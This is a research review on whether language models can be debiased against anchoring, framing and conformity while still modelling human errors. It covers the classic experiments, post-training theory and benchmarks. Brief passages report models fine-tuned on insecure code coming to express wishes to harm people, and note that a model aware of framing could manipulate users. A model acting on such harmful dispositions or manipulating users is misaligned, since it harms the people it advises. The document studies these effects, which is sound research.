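# Can human cognitive biases be trained out of language models without losing the ability to model people?

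## The biases, the models and the two abilities in question

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement in which people's answers repeatedly depart from the rules of logic or probability in the same direction. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and they reproduce some of the same errors. A model's answer can change when someone rewords the question, puts an arbitrary number beside it, or mentions what other people think.

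This is a defect in a program that gives advice, and developers would like to remove it. But people do behave this way, so a model that deals with them has to be able to anticipate it. The question is whether training can remove the errors from a model's own judgement without damaging its ability to model the people who make them.

### Three biases and the experiments behind them

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate toward a number that carries no information about the answer. In the standard demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), experimenters spun a wheel of fortune while subjects watched to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got 10 and 45 percent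 in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the effect. A common measure is the anchoring index, the gap between the two groups' median estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. It is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as much as the anchor does. Here it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

A framing effect occurs when wording alone changes people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another 155 students chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance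 that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent took the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, that they avoid risks with gains and take them with losses, and that the wording moves the reference point. Neither programme is wrong in itself, and the only error is switching between them when the wording changes, so a framing problem has no single correct answer, unlike the United Nations question.

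Social proof, or the bandwagon effect, is a shift toward an answer because others are said to hold it. The classic experiment tested conformity, which is closely related. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated one student at a time among a group of confederates, usually seven to nine. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line, and the student answered next to last. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Across 123 students, 36.8 percent of the answers in those 12 rounds were wrong, against 0.7 percent among 37 students who judged alone. About a quarter of the 123 students never went along with the group, and about another quarter did so eight times or more. The experiment measured what students would say in public, which may not have been what they believed.

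### How a language model is made

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The function's adjustable numbers are called weights. In pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions.

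Nothing in pretraining favours the correct answer over the typical one. In a report of the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the best prediction is that the group with the high number guessed high, while in a statistics textbook it is the textbook's answer. A base model has to be able to produce both, so some theorists describe it as a simulator of many writers. The next section discusses their account.

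Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example requests with good responses and adjust its weights to make similar responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that has learned the raters' preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct. The result is a post-trained model (some papers say "aligned"), which is what most people mean by a chatbot. Post-training can change the two abilities in different ways. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) raises the possibility that training on human preferences makes models more agreeable, and therefore worse stand-ins for study participants.

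Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments on bias use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose shorter dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the addition restores the original model, which is convenient for before-and-after comparisons.

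### One car, three questions

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested anchoring outside the laboratory. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers. He told half of them that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and the other half about 5,000. He asked whether that was too high or too low, then asked what the car was worth. Experts who answered straight away gave average estimates of 2,520 marks after the low figure and 3,563 after the high one, an anchoring index of 0.47. Among experts who first had to give reasons against the suggested figure, the gap between the averages was 347 marks instead of 1,043.

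Now put the same car to a language model, and replace the owner's opinion with a number that a random-number generator has just printed. There are three different things to ask. What is the car worth? What will a buyer who has seen the number say it is worth? And, with the model playing the buyer: what do you say it is worth? Suppose that tests on real buyers had found averages of 3,300 marks after the low number and 3,900 after the high one. With these invented figures, a model that did everything right would answer like this:

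| Question to the model | Generator printed 2,800 | Generator printed 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Its prediction of the average buyer's estimate | 3,300 | 3,900 |
| Its answers when playing the buyer, over many runs | spread around 3,300 | spread around 3,900 |

The top row shows susceptibility, which is how far the model's own answer moves when an irrelevant feature of the prompt changes. The other two rows show human modelling, which includes prediction (saying what people will choose) and simulation (answering as they would). The number from the generator is a cue, a piece of text that suggests an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Debiasing is any change to the prompt, the model's internal activity or its weights that aims to reduce susceptibility.

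A model can get one row right and fail on another. If it answers 3,600 everywhere, its own judgement is sound but it fails to predict buyers' answers. If it answers 3,300 and 3,900 everywhere, it predicts buyers perfectly but is as easily swayed as they are. It might also predict the averages correctly but say 3,900 every time it plays the buyer, whereas real buyers' answers would vary.

Real models show a similar split between the two abilities. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three models a text version of Asch's task, with scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine group task. When the prompt said that this was a replication of the Asch experiment, it conformed in 83.3 percent of the critical trials, often stating the correct line before giving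 the majority's answer instead. So the model's judgement of the lines was intact, and it produced the human pattern on request, but it imitated people poorly, conforming at more than twice the rate of Asch's students. This result comes from only one model (two Llama models barely reacted to the label), and naming the experiment may have worked as an instruction to conform.

The lower rows of the table list other failures. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the GPT-4o generation with a large set of human decisions and found the error its title describes, both when the models predicted people's choices and when they simulated them. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that models told to act like humans reproduced biases, but mostly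 not the way those biases change under mental load. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, simulated participants changed their minds more often than real people did, but the sizes of real people's changes varied more.

### Why an adviser needs both

A patient asking a chatbot about an operation might have a leaflet that gives the survival rate as 90 percent, or one that gives the death rate as 10 percent. The chatbot's advice should be the same whichever leaflet the patient pastes in. It should also predict that the leaflet's wording may affect the patient's own inclination, so that it can put the figure both ways before the patient decides. A chatbot that is swayed by the wording passes the error on, while one that is unaffected but assumes everyone else is too will misread the patient and see no need to explain.

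Negotiation also requires both abilities. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) simulated price negotiations and measured how much worse a buyer model did when the seller used an anchor. A person who sends such an agent to buy a car wants it not to be swayed by the seller's opening price, but also to know how its own opening offer will affect a human seller. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) make the general point that machines should be designed not to assume that the people they deal with are perfectly rational, since people reason irrationally.

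Another, deeper reason comes from the theory of inferring what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function *R*, which specifies how much the person wants each thing, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair with *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

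Armstrong and Mindermann find that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, surprisingly does not work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, or a person who wants precisely whatever he happens to do. Worse, reversing the sign of both parts of a sensible account gives a person who wants the exact opposite but fails in just the way that produces the same behaviour, and the program is hardly longer.

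In the car example, a buyer who offers more after seeing 5,000 than after seeing 2,800 could have one steady valuation but be swayed by anchors, or he could be perfectly rational and like the car more when high numbers are present. Both accounts fit every offer he will ever make. Collecting more offers does not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows his behaviour perfectly. Choosing between the accounts requires an assumption about how the buyer errs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. To work out what its user wants, an adviser therefore needs both predictions and a standard by which the printed number should not matter.

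It is less clear how much this hurts language models in practice, because they learn from more than behaviour alone. Their training text is full of people calling each other's choices foolish, and that commentary may supply normative assumptions of the required kind. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree when they judge one another's irrationality, but that these judgements vary between cultures and that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The assumptions a model learns this way are therefore not guaranteed to be correct.

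A model that can predict how the framing of a choice will influence a user can also use that framing to influence them. But a model with no account of human error isn't safe either, because if a manipulative advertisement led someone to buy a product, the model would treat the purchase as proof that they wanted it.

### When a shift is not an error

Outside the laboratory, the cue is often informative, though the discussion so far has assumed it is worthless. The owner's figure in the Opel experiment was the opinion of a man who had driven the car, so an expert could reasonably give it some weight. Some of the 1,043-mark effect may therefore reflect sound judgment. This doesn't explain all anchoring, because Mussweiler and his co-authors found it again with 31 students who had been told that the anchors were random.

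Majorities can carry even more information. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure of one answer to a yes-or-no question, and three other people, each right 70 percent of the time and judging independently, all give the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the original answer fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.3/0.7)³, or about 0.12, a probability of 11 percent. Changing one's mind is then correct. If the three had copied from one another, their agreement would count for much less. Asch chose a task that the students could settle by looking, and he still warned against equating group influence with error. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring and reducing bias in language models, acknowledges that psychologists still disagree about whether such rules of thumb are biases or sensible adaptations to ordinary life.

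In experiments on models, it can be hard in practice to tell a bias from a reasonable use of the available information. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B showed no anchoring on facts it could know and almost total anchoring on invented quantities. The number in the prompt was the only information the model had about those quantities, and Bose accepts that relying on it may have been rational, even though the result looks like a severe bias.

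Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tests whether a model is anchoring on a number or using it as information. Each question comes with a number one and a half times too high or too low. In one version the number is the output of an unrelated random-number generator; in the other, the same number comes from a reliable reference source. Jhang computes an anchoring index for each version and subtracts one from the other. If the model's answers shift equally in both versions, the number's source makes no difference to them. A model whose answers shift only for the reliable source is using information, even though that information is wrong in this experiment. A model that already knows the answer may reasonably ignore the number in both versions.

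Debiasing therefore has to weaken the influence of misleading cues while the model keeps using the helpful ones. A model that had learned to disregard every number in its prompt would pass a test with random anchors but be worse at valuing cars, because asking prices are usually evidence of what a car is worth. People face the same risk. Mussweiler and colleagues caution that their own remedy, thinking of reasons against the anchor, can spoil an accurate judgement if the anchor had not influenced it.

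## Theory: whether a model's own judgement and its model of people can be changed separately

Suppose developers train a chatbot to ignore random numbers when it values a car. Whether it will still predict that such numbers sway buyers depends on how post-training changes a base model, and theorists have given two accounts of this change. On the simulator account, post-training selects one of the many characters a base model can imitate and leaves the rest unchanged. On the agent account, it builds a single decision-maker, and the model also uses that decision-maker's habits to predict other people.

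### The simulator account

The pseudonymous writer janus named this account in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which compares a base model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how people move and act but have no goals themselves. Janus argues that a base model likewise governs how a text continues, while the goals and beliefs belong to the characters in it. Janus adds that a predictor can simulate characters with any goal and any level of competence up to its own. A more capable model should therefore be better at predicting a buyer who is swayed by an anchor.

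Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They consider a game of twenty questions in which the model has to think of an object but never settles on one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. In their view, a model treats its own character the same way, keeping many possible speakers open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on. They also describe a model, trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, that names France as the champions, which they read as a good portrayal of a knowledgeable person in 2018. By the same reasoning, a base model's anchored estimate may accurately portray someone who has been anchored.

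Shanahan and his co-authors wrote mainly about base models, but chatbots have had further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that this post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and that users are mostly talking to that character. One version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. This would explain why models that other laboratories trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, so the training would have made a malicious Assistant more likely. When the experimenters changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the models no longer expressed this wish, since writing the code was now just following instructions.

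The account's prediction about debiasing is easiest to see in a formula. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write *z* for the state of the person behind a text, including beliefs, mood and goals. With a sum in place of their integral, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, *z*) × P(*z* | prompt),

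where the sum runs over all the possible writers. Imagine only two kinds of writer, swayed ones who always give the anchored answer and careful ones who never do. If the base model gives the anchored answer 60 percent of the time, it puts a weight of 60 percent on the swayed writers. Training the Assistant to ignore random numbers moves weight to the careful writers on prompts addressed to the Assistant. It doesn't change how a swayed writer answers, and it doesn't change the weights on a prompt that makes clear that an ordinary buyer is speaking. An unbiased assistant and an intact model of people can then exist in the same set of weights.

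This argument works better for simulation than for prediction. When the model plays a buyer, the prompt selects a buyer character. When a user asks the Assistant what a buyer would say, the Assistant character still answers, and its answer can only be as good as its knowledge of buyers. An Assistant modelled on a psychologist would know about anchoring, but one modelled on a sensible layperson might not.

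The argument also assumes that the prompt can still get the model to imitate the right kind of writer after post-training. Kang and colleagues think it largely can't. They argue that developers want one consistent voice, so post-training makes the personality part of *z* nearly independent of the prompt, and the model loses the flexibility to adopt whatever personality the context suggests. That would make the model worse at modelling people even if its representation of each kind of writer were unchanged.

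### The agent account

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues that acting and predicting place opposite demands on a model. A model that carries out a long task must roughly predict what it will do later, so it benefits from making its own behaviour predictable. To predict other people's text, it has to give some probability to every continuation that a real writer might produce.

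The experiments compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained on human feedback. The post-trained versions were worse at predicting text, even the kind of chat data their training was meant to suit, and they remained worse after further training on the target texts. In their own writing, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. These models are several generations old, and the experiments support only half of the agent account. They show that post-training narrows a model, but not that a narrowed model uses its own choices to predict other people's.

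Two findings fit the idea that a model predicts people by projecting its own reasoning onto them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that post-trained models predicted people worse than base models in games of many rounds but better in one-shot games, where people stay closer to the textbook solution. Liu and colleagues found that models overrate human rationality, which is the mistake a model would make if it reasoned well and assumed that people reason the same way.

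Both accounts assume that it is easier for a network to reuse an ability than to learn a new one, but they differ on which ability it learns first. In one account, a network that has already learned to make good decisions could use the same machinery to predict other people's. Marks and colleagues argue instead that pretraining has already taught the network to model people, so the easiest way to build an Assistant is to adapt that ability rather than learn to make decisions from scratch. They acknowledge that this may change as developers do more post-training, and that reinforcement learning can produce a capable agent without any human examples, as it has in chess and Go. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and they did not notice their account becoming a worse guide to how assistants behave, though they call this an intuitive impression.

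### How people predict one another

Philosophers of mind have had a similar argument about people since the 1980s. According to simulation theory, we predict what others will do by imagining ourselves in their situation and letting our own decision-making run, without acting on the result. According to theory-theory, we rely on general knowledge about how minds work, much as we use a rough knowledge of physics to predict where a ball will land. Despite its name, simulation theory is closer to the agent account of language models than to the simulator account, which has no single decision-maker whose choices could be projected onto others.

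The two theories differ on what would happen if a car dealer were cured of anchoring overnight. If simulation theory is right, he would start to assume that his customers ignore anchors too, because he predicts their judgements with the same mental process that was just corrected. If theory-theory is right, he would go on predicting them correctly, because he knows that people are swayed by the first number they hear, and the cure doesn't change that knowledge.

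Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used biases to defend theory-theory. They pointed out that people often fail to predict errors that they are prone to themselves. If people predicted others by using their own biased reasoning to simulate them, they should predict those errors correctly. Simulation theorists reply that the imagined situation may leave something out. For example, picturing a wheel of fortune might not anchor anyone's judgement the way watching it spin does. Many philosophers now think that people use both theory and simulation.

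The psychologist Nicholas Epley and his co-authors proposed in 2004 that people take another person's perspective by starting from their own and adjusting it until the result seems plausible. People tend to stop adjusting too soon, so their own view acts as an anchor and biases their predictions toward it. This bias grew when people were rushed and shrank when they were paid to be accurate. A related error is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty well-informed people have in predicting the judgements of people who know less. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber used the name in 1989.

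Language models have a version of this problem. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters in scenes where the prompt contained something the character could not know. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a character who speaks no Spanish then tells a companion about the mirror. Every scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the rate at which characters mentioned the twin's fact. On this measure, 11 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) used speech the character could not understand in 67 percent of replies, and speech out of earshot in 72 percent. Most of these models still answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive.

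Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely let a character use information that only the model had, doing so at most 9 percent of the time in the main conditions. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26 to 3 percent on unfamiliar languages when it was set to reason for longer, much as Epley's subjects did better with more time. So a model can keep its own information out of what a character says, though in some models this was easily disrupted. Gemma-4-31B rose from 0 to 62 percent on unheard speech when Zhang changed only the layout of the data describing the scene.

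A model's own knowledge can also subtly affect the survey answers it gives as simulated people. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked simulated people to rate obscure real products and organisations along with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". The prompt told each simulated person that they had never heard of the item. In a check on two models, no simulated person claimed to know a real item. But across five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than their invented counterparts. A simulated person's claim of ignorance is evidently poor evidence that the model has set its knowledge aside. Some of the gap may come from the names, because the real ones could sound more plausible, and the study had no human respondents for comparison.

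Both experiments concern facts the model knows, whereas debiasing changes how it judges. They make it more plausible that a model projects from itself to others, but they don't show that a model trained out of anchoring will stop expecting it in people. There is also reason to be careful with the human analogy, because a child makes its own choices long before it can predict other people's well. A language model learns to predict millions of writers before post-training gives it a settled way of answering, so it has much less need to use itself as the starting point for predicting others.

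### What reward training changes, and what it can leave alone

The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes it possible to say where any damage would have to come from. Developers usually want answers that score well from a model that hasn't drifted too far from its base. Let π₀(*y* | *x*) be the base model's probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability after training, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

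Σ π(*y* | *x*) *r*(*x*, *y*) − β Σ π(*y* | *x*) log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where both sums run over the possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move away from the base model's. The number β sets the price of moving.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution for whole texts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with the prompt held fixed. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives log π = log π₀ + *r*/β + a constant, or

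π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training tilts the base model's probabilities toward answers with high rewards, and a smaller β means a steeper tilt. With no penalty at all, the best solution would put everything on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, which is close to the idea that training examples are evidence about who is speaking.

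If a prompt asks what a person would say and every answer earns the same reward, the exponential factor cancels against *Z*(*x*), and the best solution is to answer exactly as the base model does. If the prompt never comes up in training, the objective contains no term for it, so keeping the base model's answer doesn't lower the objective. The objective therefore doesn't require human modelling to get worse unless it rewards wrong answers about people. Otherwise, any harm has to come from generalisation. The same weights are used for every prompt, so changing them to alter one answer can alter others.

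The base model in the earlier example gives the anchored answer 60 percent of the time, so the odds of that answer are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the correct answer earns a reward 2β higher, the tilt multiplies these odds by exp(−2), about 0.135. The odds fall to 0.20, a probability of about 17 percent, which is the debiasing the developers wanted. In this example, 60 percent of people also give the anchored answer, and the base model predicts this correctly. If half the tilt also applies to the model's predictions about people, the odds are multiplied by exp(−1), about 0.37. They fall to 0.55, a probability of about 36 percent, so the model wrongly predicts that most people will resist the anchor.

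Leakage, in this sense, is the share of the tilt that reaches questions about other people. The simulator account in its pure form puts it at zero, and the agent account in its pure form puts it at one. The cost also depends on how hard the developers push:

| Leakage | Predicted share of anchored people after a reward gap of 2β | Predicted share after a gap of 6β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
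| One tenth | 55% | 45% |
| Half | 36% | 7% |
| All | 17% | 0.4% |

The bottom row is also the model's own rate of anchored answers. Going from 2β to 6β removes almost all of the remaining bias, but if half the tilt leaks, it also lowers accuracy about people by another 29 points. Even a leakage of one tenth, which would be hard to detect after gentle training, noticeably lowers that accuracy after heavy training.

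The Assistant's preferences do seem to leak into other speakers in at least one setting. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to pick one of two tasks by flipping a coin, and had the model complete the message. When heads meant a harmless dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The same preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model typically put the chances near even. The Assistant prefers the dice problem, but the model was writing as the user, and a preference shouldn't affect a coin flip. Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage" as one explanation, though they note that the result also fits a model with preferences of its own. The test measured task preferences in a single model, and a debiased judgement could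 leak more or less.

How much correcting a model's own judgement changes its model of people may depend on what the training examples seem to imply. An example in which the Assistant estimates correctly despite seeing a random number is equally good evidence that the Assistant is careful and that people in general ignore such numbers. If the insecure-code results are a guide, examples that make clear whose judgement is being corrected should change the model of people less.

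Real training also departs from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and a model stopped early hasn't reached the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is small and the network cannot represent the ideal solution, training may drift toward a model that gives almost the same answer every time. Such a model could not reproduce the spread of real buyers' answers.

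### What each account predicts

In their pure forms the accounts disagree about several experiments:

| Experiment | Simulator account | Agent account |
|---|---|---|
| Look for biases in the base model | They are already there, because the writers had them; post-training changes how often they appear | Post-training can add habits of its own, and these also turn up in predictions about people |
| Debias the model's own answers, then ask what people will choose | Predictions stay where they were | Predictions move toward the model's new answers |
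| Have the debiased model play an ordinary person | The bias returns once the prompt makes the speaker clear | The character is about as hard to sway as the model |
| Compare base and post-trained models as predictors of people | Little difference if the prompt calls up the right people | The post-trained model does worse wherever people depart from its own choices |
| Weaken a bias inside the network | Own answers can change without changing predictions about others | Both change together |

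A fall in accuracy about people would not by itself favour the agent account, because careless training can make a model worse at many things. For example, a model whose answers have become less varied will imitate a crowd badly, regardless of how anchors affect its own judgement. The direction of the errors is more informative. If a model projects its own judgement onto people, its errors should lean toward the answers it would now choose itself, and they should grow with stronger debiasing. General damage gives no reason to expect either pattern. An experiment therefore has to record the model's own answers and its predictions of people's answers on the same questions, before and after training, and compare both with what people actually chose.

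## Benchmarks: how far current models show these biases

Researchers measure how far a cue moves a model's own answer by asking the same question with and without the cue and comparing the answers. They have done this with thousands of questions and dozens of models, and nearly every model's answers shift under some cues. The size of the shift depends heavily on the model, the question and the scoring formula.

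### How a bias test is built

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, chose 30 biases that often come up in the management literature. For each bias they wrote a control template and a treatment template that adds the cue. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in the templates with details from 200 management scenarios, five times for each combination of bias and scenario, which gave 30,000 pairs of prompts. The team checked 300 pairs by hand and found flaws in three. They ran the whole set on 20 models from 2024 and earlier.

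In one anchoring item, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company setting a budget to promote a new service on social media. The control version has 11 options, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The treatment version has the same options after a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent, a number that a program generated.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores such items with the formula

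*s* = *k* × (*T* − *C*) / (*n* − 1),

where *C* and *T* are the average option numbers the model chooses in the control and treatment versions, and *n* is the number of options. The sign *k* is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction in which people err. Suppose a model's average choice is option 6.4 without the anchor, or 54 percent of the budget, and option 8.0 with it, or 70 percent. Its score is (8.0 − 6.4)/10 = 0.16. A score of 0 means no average shift, and 1 means a move across the whole scale.

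Malberg and colleagues instead subtract the treatment answer from the control answer and divide by the larger of the two. In some tests they first convert both answers into distances from a reference point. If the reference point is the anchor, 87 percent, the control and treatment answers are 33 and 17 points away from it, and the score is (33 − 17)/33, or 0.48. The same behaviour can score 0.16 or 0.48 depending on the formula, so the sizes of scores from different papers are not comparable.

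Malberg and colleagues, using their own formula, found average scores of 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for the bandwagon effect. Framing scores were positive in every model and varied less than bandwagon scores, which ranged from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. More capable models were not clearly less biased.

Some biases were reversed. People tend to stick with the status quo, for example, but the models preferred change, with an average score of −0.42. Because positive and negative scores cancel in an average, the overall mean was only 0.13, while the mean size of the scores, ignoring their sign, was 0.36. But mean size can reflect random choice as well as bias. A dummy model that picked options at random had a mean score of 0.00 but a mean size of 0.54, higher than any real model. The smallest Llama model looked almost unbiased, with a mean score of 0.03,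 but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. A mean score near zero can therefore come from sound judgement, from opposite biases that cancel out, or from a model that can hardly do the task. Questions with a computable correct answer, which *CogBias* uses in its paired prompts, make it easier to tell these cases apart.

### Model size and prompt detail

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases in *The Bias is in the Details*. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios, made 25 variants of each, and wrote every variant at five levels of detail. They ran some models at several settings and collected almost 2.9 million answers in total. The share of answers that matched the bias ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights.

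The Qwen2.5 family shows the effect of size most clearly, because it comes in seven sizes:

| Weights (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-consistent answers | 57% | 54% | 41% | 39% | 34% | 31% | 31% |

Increasing model size helped up to 32 billion parameters, but not beyond that. Knipper and colleagues saw a similar levelling off across all the models and expect further gains to depend more on training methods or architecture than on size.

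More detailed prompts reduced some biases and increased others. The least detailed prompts contained little more than the question, while the most detailed ones listed subtasks, described a good answer and added true background information. Availability bias, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, fell from 28 percent of answers at the lowest level of detail to 13 percent at the fourth. Overattribution, explaining behaviour by a person's character instead of the situation, rose from 33 to 48 percent at the third level, and anchoring barely changed.

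The scenarios have no control version, so these percentages don't measure susceptibility to bias. In one example, a user mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchored, but a small model might get the population that wrong even without the 130,000 figure. Another example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average. Taking the sure coins counts as a bias, though someone who needs 100 coins could sensibly take them. Because all the models were given the same prompts, the study is better evidence of how they differ than of how biased any one of them is.

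### Does longer reasoning help?

Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to quick, intuitive judgement that careful thought can correct. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so they might be expected to show less bias. Kraishan tested this on seven models from four developers, using 30 items from the Malberg collection, five for each of six biases. Each reasoning model was compared with one that answered without reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, this was the same model with thinking switched off. Thinking can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3's thinking version, so Kraishan compared them with sibling models. Kraishan ran every item ten times in each condition, for 12,350 calls in all.

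Kraishan requested thinking budgets, which are ceilings on the number of tokens a model may spend on reasoning, and also recorded how many tokens the models really used:

| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

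Only Claude reasoned much longer when given a larger budget. The service relaying the requests converted every positive budget for GPT-5.1 into much the same effort, and the other two models often went over the limit. Judged by the requested budgets alone, all four models would have seemed to reason up to eight times as long at the highest setting as at the lowest positive one, so Kraishan related bias to the number of tokens each model used.

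Reasoning models were not reliably less biased. Ignoring direction, their shifts were on average 0.031 larger than those of the comparison models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. This is consistent with no difference or a very small reduction in bias, but not with a large reduction. The shifts also did not reliably shrink in any model as it used more tokens. The longest reasoning in the data averaged about 3,400 tokens, and the effect of much longer reasoning remains untested.

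All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans. The average score was 0.163, close to the worked example above. The effect was very consistent across items, models and budgets, with an average 1.89 times the standard deviation (*d* = 1.89). Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the average on all five anchoring items, but only by 0.015, which was just short of statistical significance.

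Five items per bias is a small sample, and giving the same items to seven models does not produce 35 independent tests, because one oddly worded item can push every model the same way. Kraishan accounts for this in the statistics, which leaves several apparent effects uncertain. The average for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, was −0.586, but its interval ran from −0.914 to 0.031.

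### Are some biases reversed?

The most surprising of Kraishan's findings is that framing was reliably reversed. The models shifted when the wording changed, but against the human direction. Three other biases also leaned the wrong way in all seven models, though not reliably. The full collection had given the opposite result for the same biases:

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues, 20 models | Kraishan, seven models |
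|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.163 |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.586 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.139 |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.070 |

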